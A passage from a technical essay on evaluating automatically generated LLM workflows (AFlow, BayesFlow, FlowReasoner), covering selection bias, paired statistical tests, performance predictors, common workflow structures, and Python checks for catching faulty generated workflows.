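on average. The bound doesn't require the candidates' errors to be independent. It grows very slowly with the number of candidates, so going from 20 to 100 raises it by only a quarter. Cutting it in half, however, takes four times as many runs, or four times as many problems. In the HumanEval example, with the standard error of 5.2 points as s, the bound is 12.8 points. That is more than the ten points that separate 90% from a perfect score, so for small and easy validation sets the exact calculation is more useful.

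The winner's curse inflates the validation score but not AFlow's published results, because Zhang and colleagues report the winner's score on 131 problems not used in the search. It can still mislead the search. AFlow never scores a workflow a second time, so one with a lucky early score stays at the top of the list and receives most of the later edits, while real improvements score below it. In the MATH log described earlier, the best workflow came in round 5 and nothing beat it in rounds 6 to 19. The meta-agent may have stopped proposing useful changes, or the round-5 score may have been lucky. Scoring that workflow again would have helped to tell which.

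Selection can also happen after the search, when researchers try two workflows, or two versions of their system, on the test problems and report the better one. This biases the published number in the same way. A later section covers a report that the ADAS experiments compared candidates on test data, which would cause this bias.

### Scoring the winner again

Tian and colleagues designed their experiments to address these problems, and most of their rules are easy to copy. Their benchmark, DeepPlanning, asks an agent to plan trips that meet a list of constraints and scores each plan between 0 and 1. They set aside 72 of the 120 tasks before running any experiments and used only the other 48 to make decisions.

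One study first measured the noise in its scores. A single run over the tasks had a standard deviation of 0.023, and the noisiest configuration had a much higher one. Four runs of one unchanged harness scored 0.171, 0.096, 0.176 and 0.190. Based on these measurements, the study set the minimum reliable difference between configurations at 0.07 with a single run of each, 0.05 when averaging two runs, 0.035 with four and 0.02 with sixteen.

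The number of runs per candidate was set at four. In a search over 10 to 30 candidates, the bound on selection bias is 0.05 to 0.06 with one run per candidate, which is larger than many real improvements. Four runs reduce the bound to 0.025 to 0.030.

Their most useful rule is to score a winner again. In each round the meta-agent proposes two edits, and the search keeps the better one if it passes a set of checks. It then runs the new harness four more times and discards the score that won the round. Because the new runs played no part in the selection, their score is as likely to be too low as too high, and the next round's candidates compete against an unbiased score. In AFlow, five extra runs for each workflow that reaches the top three would serve the same purpose.

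The 72 held-out tasks test whether a harness has merely adapted to the tasks used in the search, which fresh runs on those same tasks can't show. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the search raised the score by 0.143 on the 48 tasks it used and by 0.133 on the held-out ones. On a 9-billion-parameter model, the gains were 0.056 and 0.119. An automatic search can therefore find improvements that carry over to new tasks, at least when done this carefully and on a benchmark where the starting scores were low.

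Wang, Zhu and colleagues got a much less encouraging result on Terminal-Bench. Searching for a better harness raised the average score by only 2.1 points over a single attempt with the original harness, even though the search could use the grading tests. That gain is hard to tell from noise, since the unchanged harness with GPT-5.4 mini, averaged over two runs, scores 59.4% in one of their results tables and 56.9% in the other. They also found that the gains generalised poorly to tasks outside the search, so scores on the search tasks overstate the improvement.

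Tian and colleagues found that the same configuration could score up to 0.05 higher or lower on a different night, even when they kept the serving software fixed. They therefore compared only results from the same night wherever they could. Many workflow papers copy baseline scores from earlier papers, which adds differences in model versions, prompts and graders to this night-to-night variation.

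### Comparing workflows on the same problems

When two workflows attempt the same problems, both succeed or both fail on most of them, and those problems don't help show which workflow is better. Let b be the number of problems that only workflow A solves, c the number that only B solves, and n the total number of problems. The difference in score is (b − c)/n. If the workflows are equally good, each of the b + c problems is equally likely to have been solved by A or by B. McNemar's test uses this to calculate how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be.

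AFlow solved four more of the 131 HumanEval test problems than the best hand-designed methods. If it solved everything they solved plus those four, the chance of a split at least this lopsided is 2 × 0.5⁴, or 12.5%. If it solved eight problems that they missed and missed four that they solved, the chance is 39%. Neither result is significant at the usual 5% level. These calculations treat the scores as coming from one run, although they are averages of three. The smallest lead that can reach significance is six problems to none, which gives 3.1%. Six problems is 4.6 percentage points on the 131 test problems and 18 points on the 33 validation problems.

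AFlow solved about ten more problems than a single call. Let b be the number of problems only AFlow solved, and c the number only the single call solved. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a gap at least this large would be 0.2% with b = 10 and c = 0, and 3% with b = 14 and c = 4. The gain is therefore probably real. Results tables usually give only the totals, so readers have to guess b and c. Papers could fix this by publishing both numbers, or the results for every problem.

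The share of problems on which the workflows disagree also determines how many problems a comparison needs. If they disagree on 10% of problems and the true difference is 3 points, detecting it with one run of each workflow per problem takes about 870 problems. HumanEval has 164, and the full MBPP barely has enough. Detecting improvements of this size takes a larger benchmark, such as BigCodeBench, or several benchmarks together.

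With several runs per workflow, the simplest method is to take each problem's average for both workflows, subtract, and see how much the mean difference changes when the problems are resampled at random. This is a bootstrap, and it takes a few lines:

```python
import random

def paired_interval(a, b, draws=10_000):
    # a[i], b[i]: share of runs in which each workflow solved problem i
    diff = [x - y for x, y in zip(a, b)]
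    n = len(diff)
    means = sorted(sum(random.choices(diff, k=n)) / n for _ in range(draws))
    return means[int(0.025 * draws)], means[int(0.975 * draws)]
```

If the interval contains zero, the data don't show which workflow is better. On very small sets with few disagreements, the interval tends to be too narrow, and McNemar's test is safer.

### Common random numbers

Scoring workflows on the same problems also helps during training. If each workflow in a GRPO group gets its own random sample of problems, one may win because its sample was easy, and training then reinforces whatever that workflow contained. Luo and colleagues therefore use a shared sample when they train MetaFlow, a technique known in simulation research as common random numbers.

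The reason it works is that the variance of a difference between two scores is

Var(R_A − R_B) = Var(R_A) + Var(R_B) − 2 Cov(R_A, R_B)

The covariance is zero when the two workflows are scored on separate samples and usually positive when they share one, because a hard problem is hard for both. The expected difference is the same either way.

For example, suppose workflows A and B always solve the same half of the problems, and on the other half A succeeds 40% of the time and B 50%. Their true scores are 70% and 75%. If each is tested on 50 problems, the difference between their measured scores has a standard deviation of 8.9 points when the problems are sampled separately and 7.0 points when both workflows get the same ones. Using the same problems therefore reduces the noise as much as testing on 60% more problems would, without any extra runs. But the noise is still larger than the true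 gap of 5 points, and the better workflow scores higher only about three times in four.

A task-level search like AFlow's scores all candidates on the same validation problems, a form of common random numbers. This makes each comparison more precise, but over twenty rounds the search can adapt to those particular problems. MetaFlow's training avoids that by drawing new problems for each group. A search can get most of both benefits by comparing candidates on one fixed set and then scoring the best few on a second validation set. The test problems are then used only once, to compare the winner with the baseline. This requires a larger benchmark than HumanEval, which is too small to split three ways.

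### Predicting a score without running the workflow

All these remedies require more runs. A *performance predictor* is meant to reduce the number of runs needed by estimating a workflow's score from its text. Trirat, Jeong and Hwang (2025), in *Multi-View Encoders for Performance Prediction in LLM-Based Agentic Workflows*, built Agentic Predictor, a small neural network that takes in a workflow and a problem and predicts whether the workflow will solve the problem.

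The network encodes the workflow in three parts. The first part treats it as a graph, with model calls as nodes and the flow of information as edges. It uses three copies of this graph, whose nodes carry the prompts in one, the code of each call in another, and the operator types in the third, and combines them with an attention layer. The second part encodes the whole program, and the third encodes all the prompts together. A final layer merges the results with a representation of the problem and outputs the probability of success. When graded runs are scarce, the network can first train on unscored workflows by learning to reconstruct its inputs and to recognise which graph, code and prompts belong to the same workflow.

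Trirat and colleagues tested the predictor on a public collection of workflows with known results. The part that covers HumanEval and MBPP contains 38 workflows from AFlow and 739 from another system, G-Designer. On AFlow's code workflows, the predictor was right 85.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for a simple neural network and 84.7% for the best existing graph-based method. Its *utility*, the share of the truly best workflows that appear among the predicted best, was 80.1%, just over two percentage points ahead of the best alternative.

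Utility is more useful than accuracy for a search. Accuracy is hard to interpret because workflows often solve between 70% and 95% of the problems in HumanEval and MBPP, and a predictor that always answers "solved" would be right just as often.

The test was also easier than a real search, where the candidates are new. Trirat and colleagues split their data at random. If each item is one workflow run on one problem, as the sample counts suggest, then nearly every workflow and problem in the test data also appeared in training in other combinations. The network could do well by learning which problems are hard and which of the 38 workflows are good. In a harder experiment, closer to a real search, the network trained on AFlow's workflows and was tested on G-Designer's. Its average accuracy over coding, mathematics and reasoning fell to 62.1%, and its average utility to 58.5%. The best alternative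 scored 59.5% and 55.3%.

Asking a language model for the prediction doesn't seem to work either. GPT-4.1, with five examples in its prompt, reached 62.9% accuracy and 58.9% utility, compared with 85.0% and 81.4% for the trained network. In the SCALE study from the previous section, a meta-agent's predictions from the code alone had almost no correlation with the measured scores.

A predictor is therefore best used as a filter. A search can generate many candidates, rank them with the predictor and run only the top few. Ranking takes 0.054 milliseconds per workflow, and training the predictor takes about 1.2 hours on one data-centre GPU. Collecting the training data takes the most compute. Training on four fifths of the AFlow code data requires about 5,900 graded runs, while a whole AFlow search on HumanEval takes at most 3,300. Pretraining without scores reduces the number of graded runs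 needed, and with a tenth of the labels the predictor still averaged over 73% accuracy across all the datasets. For a single benchmark, though, running the candidates would usually take less compute than training a predictor.

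## The structures that generated workflows share

AFlow, BayesFlow and FlowReasoner find workflows in different ways, but the coding workflows printed in their papers are built from the same few steps. The workflows write several drafts, choose one, run it on visible tests and have the worker repair what fails. They differ in which of these steps they leave out and how they order the rest.

The resemblance is weak evidence that this design is the best possible. AFlow and BayesFlow both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the meta-agent, FlowReasoner learned by imitating DeepSeek R1, and the training data for all these models presumably covered voting and self-repair. AFlow's prompt for the meta-agent even lists review, revision and ensembles as methods to consider.

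### Three published workflows

Condensed, the best MBPP workflow that Zhang and colleagues found with AFlow is:

```python
drafts = []
for _ in range(3):
    drafts.append(await generate(problem, entry_point, CODE_PROMPT))
pick = await ensemble(drafts, problem)              # worker names one letter
passed, code = await test(problem, pick, entry_point)   # up to 3 repairs inside
if passed:
    return code
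return await custom(problem, pick, code, FIX_PROMPT)    # submitted untested
```

The loop sends the worker, GPT-4o-mini, the same prompt three times at temperature 0, so the three drafts will often be nearly identical. The ensemble step then adds the worker's opinion of them. The workflow first gets information from outside the model when Test runs the visible assertion.

The prompt of the last call, which Zhang and colleagues call ingenious, probably explains little of the score. The workflow reaches that call only after the code has failed four test runs, and a mix-up in the listing leaves the error message out of it.

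The MBPP workflow that Yuan and colleagues print for BayesFlow has no ensemble step:

```python
drafts = await call_llm(request, temperature=0.2, n=2)
reports = [exec_code(d, entry_point) for d in drafts]
for draft, report in zip(drafts, reports):
    if report == "no error":
        return draft
fixed = await call_llm(debug_request(drafts[0], reports[0]), temperature=0.1)
if exec_code(fixed, entry_point) == "no error":
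    return fixed
return await call_llm(retry_request(problem, drafts, reports), temperature=0.3)
```

The worker writes two drafts in one request, and the program runs both and submits the first to pass. If both fail, the worker repairs the first draft using its error report, and the program tests the repair. If the repair also fails, the worker sees both drafts and their reports and writes one more solution, which the workflow submits untested. The workflow never asks a model to judge which draft is better. It needs two to four answers from the worker per problem, while AFlow's workflow needs four to eight.

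BayesFlow's meta-agent wrote a different kind of program for DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with nothing to execute. The worker analyses the question and produces two lines of reasoning, then a further call compares them and gives the answer. The meta-agent had no ready-made ensemble operator in either case, so it seems to have relied on the model's judgement where it had no test to run.

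FlowReasoner's workflow for a HumanEval problem, listing the prime factors of an integer from smallest to largest, is shorter still:

```python
drafts = [await generate(problem, p) for p in (PROMPT_A, PROMPT_B, PROMPT_C)]
return await custom("\n---\n".join(drafts), ENSEMBLE_PROMPT)
```

The three prompts differ, so the drafts can vary even at temperature 0. The final call may pick one draft or merge several into new code. The program receives a list of test cases but never uses it. Running the drafts on an input such as 8, which should give `[2, 2, 2]`, would require no model calls. Gao and colleagues present this workflow as a success because it solved the problem, but a single o1-mini call solves more than 95% of HumanEval, so one solved problem is weak evidence for the design.

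FlowReasoner's workflows for BigCodeBench are longer. For the traffic-data task described earlier, the workflow generates code and runs Test. If the code fails, the worker writes an analysis of the error, and the program adds it to the generation prompt and tries again, for up to three attempts in total. An outer loop repeats this process and collects a passing solution from each round, and an ensemble step then chooses among them. If FlowReasoner's Test operator repairs code as AFlow's does, one round of the outer loop can make 14 worker calls: three drafts, two error analyses and nine repairs.

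For a second BigCodeBench task, plotting weather data, FlowReasoner wrote a workflow that looks similar but never runs the code. It analyses the requirements, writes one draft and then "tests" it up to three times. In each test, the worker reads the code beside the test cases and predicts whether they would pass, and the program checks the reply for the word "failed".

The table lists what each step can add to what the workflow already has.

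| Step | What it adds | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Another draft from the same prompt | Variety, if the temperature is above 0 | Drafts tend to share a misreading of the task |
| A draft from a different prompt | More variety | The same model still makes many of the same errors |
| Running visible tests | Evidence of what the code does | The tests cover few cases |
| Repair with an error message | New code informed by that evidence | The repair may fit only the visible test |
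| Ensemble by reading | The worker's opinion of several drafts | The worker may favour the error it usually makes |
| Review without running | The worker's opinion of one draft | A wrong opinion can lead to a harmful rewrite |

### Why voting gains so little

One GPT-4o-mini call solves 71.8% of MBPP. If five drafts failed independently, the chance that at least three were right would be

Σ_{k=3}^{5} C(5, k) · 0.718^k · 0.282^(5−k) = 0.860

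so a majority vote should reach about 86%. Zhang and colleagues measured 73.6% for a method that generates five answers and takes the most consistent one. It gained 1.8 of the 14.2 points that independence would allow. On HumanEval, where one call solves 87.0%, the same formula predicts 98.2%, and the measured score was 91.6%.

The formula is too optimistic because it treats every problem as equally hard. In practice, the worker nearly always solves some problems and nearly always fails others. For example, the description of the MBPP task about the smallest missing element leaves out two of the three arguments. A worker that sees only the description will probably write a one-argument function all five times, so the vote will select a wrong answer.

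*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) expresses this as a factor that multiplies the error rate e when a model draws m samples. The factor is 1 when errors are perfectly correlated and falls to e^(m−1) when they are independent. Reaching e^(m−1) also requires a perfect selector, which fails only when all m samples are wrong. A majority vote does worse. For five drafts on MBPP, the factor could range from 1 down to 0.006. The measured scores give 0.264/0.282, or 0.94, which is almost no benefit.

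Voting has worked much better elsewhere, adding 17.9 points in the original experiments on GSM8K. *Beyond Exponential Decay* attributes that increase to errors that differed from one sample to the next, and cites evidence that the gain from voting shrinks as a model's single-attempt accuracy improves. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this. On GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini scored 92.4% with step-by-step prompting and only 92.7% with a vote over five answers added.

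### What an executed test can do that a vote can't

A vote favours the most common answer, so it hurts on problems where most drafts are wrong. A test can let through a single right draft that four wrong ones would outvote. The table compares voting and testing when the worker writes five independent drafts, each correct with probability p. The "weak test" lets half of the wrong drafts pass, and the workflow returns the first draft that passes.

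| Chance that one draft is right | Majority of five | First to pass a weak test | First to pass a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 18% | 41% |
| 30% | 16% | 46% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 97% |
| 70% | 84% | 82% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 99% | 95% | 100% |

On the hard problems, even the weak test is far better than voting. It is slightly worse on the easy ones, because it can return a wrong draft that four correct drafts would have outvoted. The obvious remedy is to discard the drafts that fail the test and then vote among the rest.

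Neither method helps if all the drafts are wrong. The workflow then needs new code, which the worker can base on an error message. On MBPP, AFlow's workflow scored 11.6 points above a single call, while voting scored 1.8 above. AFlow's three drafts were probably near copies, so most of its gain probably comes from the repairs and from the information about the task in the visible assertion. No experiment separates these two effects on MBPP.

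A workflow can also vote among drafts without known right answers by running them and comparing their outputs. Comparing their text is less useful because two correct solutions may share almost no lines. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) describes a method that runs every draft on a set of inputs, discards those that crash or time out, and returns the one whose outputs agree most with the others. It gives partial credit for agreement on some of the inputs, because strict voting would count two good solutions that differ on one edge case as different answers. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 32 drafts per problem, the method passed 40% on a recent version of LiveCodeBench. *Semantic Voting* (2026) has a language model write the inputs and groups drafts whose outputs match exactly.

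*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) treats passing tests and agreeing with other drafts as two ways to estimate the probability that a draft is correct. Agreement is the weaker estimate when the drafts misread the task in the same way, because they then agree on the wrong outputs.

### Choosing before testing

AFlow's MBPP workflow chooses one of three drafts and then tests it. If the worker picks a wrong draft, the Test step tries to repair that one, and any correct draft among the other two is discarded. BayesFlow's workflow tests every draft before choosing one.

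Suppose each of three drafts is right half the time, independently, the ensemble step picks no better than chance, and a single repair succeeds half the time. The two orders then solve the problem with these probabilities:

| Visible test | Choose, then test | Test all, then choose |
|---|---|---|
| Catches every wrong draft | 75.0% | 93.8% |
| Catches half of the wrong drafts | 62.5% | 66.4% |

Testing first gives better results in both rows, but most of the gain is lost when the test is weak. AFlow's workflow would do somewhat better than the left-hand column shows, because it allows more than one repair. The two orders give the same result if the three drafts are identical. AFlow's search may have settled on the worse order because its worker ran at temperature 0, so discarding two drafts lost little.

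The better order is just as short:

```python
drafts = await asyncio.gather(*[write_code(problem, p) for p in PROMPTS])
reports = [run_visible_tests(d, entry_point) for d in drafts]
passing = [d for d, r in zip(drafts, reports) if r is None]
if len(passing) == 1:
    return passing[0]
if passing:
    return await choose(passing, problem)
return await repair(problem, drafts[0], reports[0])
```

Testing the extra drafts takes no model calls, and the program skips the ensemble call whenever fewer than two drafts pass. FlowReasoner's traffic workflow tests before ensembling too. BayesFlow's lead over AFlow on MBPP also favours testing first, but the two workflows differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to the order alone.

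### Self-Refine: opinion without evidence

People designed both the repair loop and the draft-and-test pattern by hand before any search produced them. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had the model criticise and rewrite its own answer for up to four rounds, with no outside information. The method worked well where a reader can judge the result from the text. When the task was to make programs run faster, GPT-4 improved 36.0% of the programs with Self-Refine and 27.3% without it. Specific criticism helped more than general advice, and the first round helped most. Averaged over three models, the score on that task rose from 22.0 to 27.0 after one round and to 28.8 after three.

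On mathematics the gain was 0.2 points or less. The models could not identify which answers were wrong, and ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. The gain rose to more than five points when an outside source indicated whether the current answer was wrong. Running tests can provide this information for code.

The formula for a repair step from the first section can include the harm that a mistaken review does. Let a be the chance that the review flags a right draft and b the chance that the rewrite then breaks it. The workflow succeeds with probability

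p · (1 − a · b) + (1 − p) · d · r

where d is again the share of wrong drafts the review catches and r the share of those that the rewrite fixes. With correct visible tests, a is zero. Suppose instead that a review flags 6% of drafts regardless of whether they are right, that a rewrite fixes half of the wrong ones and that it breaks a quarter of the right ones. Starting from 71.8%, the score falls by about 0.2 points. If a review can't tell right from wrong, it helps only when r/b exceeds p/(1 − p). That ratio is 2.5 for a worker that solves 71.8% of problems and 19 for one that solves 95%, so a blind review becomes harder to justify as the worker improves.

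Measured results are mixed. In Zhang and colleagues' runs with GPT-4o-mini, Self-Refine scored two points below a single call on MBPP (69.8%) and slightly above a single call on HumanEval (87.8%).

### AlphaCodium: keeping options open

Ridnik, Kredo and Friedman (2024), in *Code Generation with AlphaCodium*, built a much longer workflow for CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems with about 200 hidden tests each. It runs in this order:

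1. The model describes the problem in bullet points and explains why each public test gives its output.
2. It proposes two or three solutions in words and ranks them.
3. It writes six to eight more tests.
4. It writes code for one of the proposed solutions and runs it, trying again until the tests pass or a limit is reached. If nothing passes, the workflow continues with the code whose output came closest.
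5. It repairs that code against the public tests, then against its own tests.

The ranking in step 2 only sets priorities. The lower-ranked solutions stay available because Ridnik and colleagues wanted to avoid decisions that the workflow couldn't reverse. AFlow's ensemble step makes such a decision before any code has run.

Generated tests let a program check code against the model's understanding of the problem. Ridnik and colleagues argue that a few correct input-output pairs are easier to produce than a full solution. But some of the generated tests will be wrong, and changing correct code to pass a wrong test can break it. AlphaCodium limits this damage with *test anchors*. Every test the code has passed, starting with the public ones, becomes an anchor, and each later repair must still pass all of them. *ExeCRE* (2026) is more cautious. It runs generated reference code, estimates the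 code's reliability from how consistently it behaves, and adds tests based on that code to the repair loop only if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

AlphaCodium raised GPT-4's score from 19% to 44% on the 107 validation problems and from 12% to 29% on the 165 test problems. These are pass@5 scores, so they aren't comparable with the pass@1 figures for generated workflows. AlphaCodium also made 15 to 20 model calls per submission, while the baseline made one.

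AFlow's search produced a variant for MBPP that Zhang and colleagues compare to AlphaCodium. The variant includes a call that writes three to five extra assertions. It only partly resembles AlphaCodium, because it just adds those assertions to the problem text and the Test operator never runs them.

Ridnik and colleagues also found no improvement from showing the model its previous failed solutions or from adding the last 50 lines of the execution trace to the error message. BayesFlow's final step shows the worker its failed drafts, so the step may help mainly by producing another attempt. However, the two experiments used different models, and BayesFlow's step also includes the error reports.

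### Patterns across 28,568 workflows

Three printed workflows are a small sample, and authors choose which ones to print. Cadet, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, studied all 28,568 workflows that ran, including the bad ones, from 1,701 AFlow searches on 26 kinds of logic puzzle. GPT-5.4 was the meta-agent, and its mini and nano versions were the workers. The researchers replaced AFlow's operators with six patterns of cooperation between workers, such as debate or a shared document.

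A language model agent then spent 300 trials writing scripts that extract features from the workflows' code and prompts and use them to predict scores. Cadet and colleagues checked the resulting patterns on searches that the agent had not seen. Three held up:

| Feature of the workflow | Median difference in score on unseen searches |
|---|---|
| Starts with parallel, separate drafts and one call that combines them | −4.5 points |
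| Includes a document that workers read and add to in turn | +13.5 points |
| Has longer prompts than the median | +11.8 points |

The first result concerns the opening of AFlow's MBPP workflow and all of FlowReasoner's prime-factor workflow. The effect was small, and it was clearly negative on only four of the 12 puzzles in that comparison and clearly positive on none. This fits the argument about voting, since the combining call has only the drafts to work from.

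The puzzles came without tools, however, so no workflow could run code or check an answer. The study therefore can't show how well parallel drafts work when a test follows them. The shared document roughly resembles the error reports that some coding workflows carry from one attempt to the next, but it is unclear whether it would help there. Using the shared document also cost about twice as much as debate.

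The comparisons are also observational. A search tends to build on its best workflows, and later workflows may have both longer prompts and higher scores for other reasons. Cadet and colleagues don't claim that longer prompts themselves cause the higher scores. Still, code features alone explained 52% of the variation in scores on validation searches, and adding prompt features raised this to 64%.

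## How generated workflows fail, and how to catch it

The FlowReasoner paper includes several workflows that succeeded and three that failed, one for each benchmark. Gao and colleagues don't explain the failures, so any diagnosis has to come from the code. The listings leave out the prompts and may be shortened in other ways, so the program that ran may not have had the faults they show. Even so, these faults are easy to make, and anyone who generates workflows should check for them before running thousands of problems.

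Most of the checks don't need a real model. A fake worker, which returns fixed replies and records every prompt it receives, is enough:

```python
class FakeWorker:
    def __init__(self, reply):
        self.reply = reply        # a function from prompt to text
        self.prompts = []

    async def __call__(self, prompt):
        self.prompts.append(prompt)
        return self.reply(prompt)
```

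It costs nothing to call, and it can push a workflow into branches that a good worker would rarely reach.

### Workflows that don't run

Luo and colleagues tested MetaFlow with the unfamiliar vector-search operator on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, and 31 of its 100 workflows scored zero. They say the likely cause was syntax errors or wrong use of operators, but in their conclusion they call the figure a syntax error rate. The difference matters because a parser finds a syntax error in milliseconds, whereas a wrong operator call usually shows up only when the program reaches it.

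Crashes explain only part of the shortfall. The 100 workflows averaged 0.29, against 0.46 for the plain retrieval baseline. Without the 31 zeros, the average is 0.29/0.69, or 0.42, still below the baseline. A *dry run*, which executes each workflow on one or two problems first, would mainly have avoided wasted runs. Luo and colleagues evaluated every workflow on 100 questions, so up to 3,100 of the 10,000 runs went to programs that could not score.

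Some of FlowReasoner's listings use names they never define. The call function receives only `problem` and `test_cases`, but three workflows pass `entry_point` to the code generator. Two of them plot weather data and reverse the words in a string, and the third, which failed, was meant to extract links from a web page. If the listings were complete, Python would raise a `NameError` at the first request for code. Gao and colleagues count the weather and reverse-words workflows as successes, so the definition was probably outside the listing, perhaps in a global variable.

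The weather workflow also uses an undefined `max_iterations`, but only in the prompt for improving a rejected solution. Python looks up a name only when it executes the line that uses it, so unless the name is defined elsewhere, the workflow crashes whenever it rejects the first draft and otherwise runs normally. A dry run on an easy problem would miss the error. A static checker such as pyflakes reports undefined names without running the code, and a test with a fake worker whose drafts are always rejected would trigger the crash.

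A third fault may explain two of the three published failures. The failed MBPP workflow, which counts the characters in a string that have vowels as neighbours, passes an argument called `context` to the code generator. So does the failed HumanEval workflow, which decides whether a number is the sum of exactly four positive even numbers. None of the successful listings does this. In the workflows that Zhang and colleagues print, the same generator takes only the problem, the function name and an instruction, while a different AFlow operator, ContextualGenerate, takes a `context`. The trained model may have passed ContextualGenerate's argument to the wrong operator. If FlowReasoner's generator has no such parameter, both workflows crashed with a `TypeError`, and the weaknesses in their design did not cause the failures. A static check can catch this by comparing the argument names in each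 call with the operator's signature.

### Imagined tests

In the weather and reverse-words workflows, the worker only predicts whether the code would pass, and the program searches the reply for "failed". The vowel workflow searches for "all passed" instead.

The search adds errors of its own. The table shows how the programs would interpret four replies, which are invented but ordinary.

| Worker's reply | Search for "failed" | Search for "all passed" |
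|---|---|---|
| All tests passed. | accepts the code | treats it as a failure |
| No tests failed. | asks for a rewrite | treats it as a failure |
| All passed except the third. | accepts the code | treats it as a pass |
| The third call raises a TypeError. | accepts the code | treats it as a failure |

The missing prompts may require a fixed wording that avoids these mistakes, but the larger problem would remain. The worker can misread the code in review just as it did when writing it. A worker that wrongly treats a list as starting at position 1 will do the same in review and judge that its code passes.

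Forcing a failure can reveal a workflow whose "test" step never runs the code. The check replaces the draft with a function that always returns `None`, then lets the real worker do the "test". A workflow that executes the code will always reject this draft on a test that expects a value, while one that relies on a model's judgment will reject it only most of the time. A static check traces where `test_cases` is used. If it appears only in prompts, the workflow has no test. The fix in these three cases is to call the Test operator, which Gao and colleagues had made available.

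If a workflow has nothing to execute, the program should at least ask for a single word, PASS or FAIL, and treat any other reply as an error.

### Returning code that no test has seen

The vowel workflow has a further fault, and it would remain even if the tests were real. Leaving out the logging, it is:

```python
analysis = await custom(problem, ANALYZE_PROMPT)
draft = await generate(problem, GENERATE_PROMPT, context=analysis)
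verdict = await custom([draft, test_cases[:3]], TEST_PROMPT)
if "all passed" in verdict.lower():
    return await generate(problem, OPTIMIZE_PROMPT, context=draft)
return await generate(problem, FIX_PROMPT, context=[draft, verdict])
```

If the verdict is good, the worker "optimises" the draft. If the verdict is bad, the worker fixes it. Either way, the program returns the new version without checking it, even when the first draft was correct.

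Suppose the worker's first draft is right 72% of the time, GPT-4o-mini's approximate score on MBPP, and a rewrite breaks one right draft in twenty. Those broken drafts lower accuracy by 3.6 points, so the workflow, which makes four calls, has to repair 13% of the wrong drafts just to match the accuracy of a single call.

An untested final step can be harmless. AFlow's best MBPP workflow ends with an untested fix, but the code being fixed has already failed the visible test. If that test is correct, the code was already wrong, so the fix can't break a working solution.

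FlowReasoner's traffic-data workflow may return untested code for a different reason. It runs the Test operator on a draft and, if the operator reports success, saves `solution['response']`, the original draft. AFlow's Test operator returns its repaired code in a separate field, and AFlow's own workflow returns that field. If FlowReasoner's operator does the same, a draft that passed only after repair is saved to the list of good solutions unrepaired. The final ensemble step could then pick a draft that had failed the tests.

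Both faults disappear if the system retests before returning. The code around the workflow can test every piece of code the worker produces and remember what passed:

```python
passed = []                                  # reset for every problem

def remember(code, entry_point):             # call on every code reply
    if run_visible_tests(code, entry_point) is None:
        passed.append(code)

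answer = await workflow(problem, entry_point)
if run_visible_tests(answer, entry_point) is not None and passed:
    answer = passed[-1]
```

This catches only damage that the visible tests detect. To measure the rest, a builder can run the workflow on validation problems with the reference solution in place of the first draft and the real worker for every later call. Any wrong answer then comes from the workflow breaking a correct solution, and the failure rate is the harm term a · b from the previous section's formula.

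### Repairs without a test result

The failed HumanEval workflow has two calls. The first writes a solution. A comment above the second reads "Test and refine solution", but the program runs no test. It sends the worker the first solution and the list of test cases, asks for a refined version and returns it.

The correct solution is one line, since a number is the sum of four positive even numbers exactly when it is even and at least 8. A worker might forget the lower limit, or assume that the four numbers must differ, which would raise the limit to 20. Running the function on 6 and 8 would expose either mistake. Without test results, the worker has to guess whether the code needs changing, and the prompt's request for refinement suggests that it does. Since o1-mini rarely fails on HumanEval, it probably solved this easy problem on the first call. If so, the failure came from the second call,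 through either a harmful rewrite or the `context` argument.

AFlow's best MBPP workflow makes a subtler version of this mistake. Its last call fills in a template with the fields "Failed solution" and "Error". "Failed solution" receives the draft that the ensemble step chose, before any repairs. "Error" receives `test_result['solution']`, which is the latest rewritten code in the operator printed in the AFlow paper. The worker is therefore told to analyse the error but gets two different programs, one of them labelled as an error message. FlowReasoner's traffic workflow fills in its "Error" field the same way, then uses an entire call to analyse it.

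To find such gaps, a builder can make every test fail with a recognisable message and look for that message in the prompts:

```python
fake = FakeWorker(lambda prompt: WRONG_CODE)
workflow.worker = fake
workflow.run_tests = lambda *args: "MARKER-7391"
await workflow(problem, entry_point)
blind = [p for p in fake.prompts if "MARKER-7391" not in p]
```

The list `blind` should contain only the prompts for drafting and choosing. In AFlow's workflow, the prompts for the three repairs inside Test would contain the marker, but the prompt for the last call would not. The fake worker must reply to the ensemble prompt with a letter, so a real version of this check needs a slightly longer reply function.

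### Answers that aren't plain code

The failed BigCodeBench workflow has to produce a function that extracts the text and address of every link on a web page. It makes six worker calls to analyse the problem, select an algorithm, and write, review, improve and explain the code. It never uses the test cases it receives. Its last lines join the improved code and the explanation into one string, under a comment about adding the explanation to the solution.

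The grader executes that string as Python, so an English sentence after the function causes a syntax error, and even correct code scores zero. The explanation would be harmless inside a comment or docstring, and the last lines of the listing are too damaged to tell whether it was. A wrong solution could also explain the failure, since o1-mini often fails on BigCodeBench.

AFlow's workflow has a similar risk. Its final fix comes from the free-text Custom operator, although the template includes an instruction for the meta-agent to use the code generator for standard code. A worker often wraps code in a Markdown block with a sentence or two around it. Whether this matters depends on how the evaluation script extracts the answer.

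An output check takes a few lines and can run on every answer:

```python
import ast

def output_problem(code, entry_point):
    try:
        tree = ast.parse(code)
    except SyntaxError as error:
        return f"not valid Python: {error}"
    names = {n.name for n in tree.body if isinstance(n, ast.FunctionDef)}
    return None if entry_point in names else f"no function {entry_point}"
```

If the check finds a problem, the system can extract the code from the Markdown block or fall back on an earlier version that parses. During a search, the message should go to the meta-agent, because a workflow that always adds an explanation will score zero on every problem, and the meta-agent can't tell why from the score alone.

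### A step with no effect

As the previous section noted, AFlow's AlphaCodium-like workflow for MBPP adds generated assertions to the problem text, where the Test operator apparently never runs them. The relevant part is:

```python
extra = await custom([problem, best], GENERATE_TESTS_PROMPT)    # 3-5 assertions
enhanced = problem + "\n\nAdditional test cases:\n" + extra
result = await test(problem=enhanced, solution=best, entry_point=entry_point)
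if result["result"]:
    return result["solution"]
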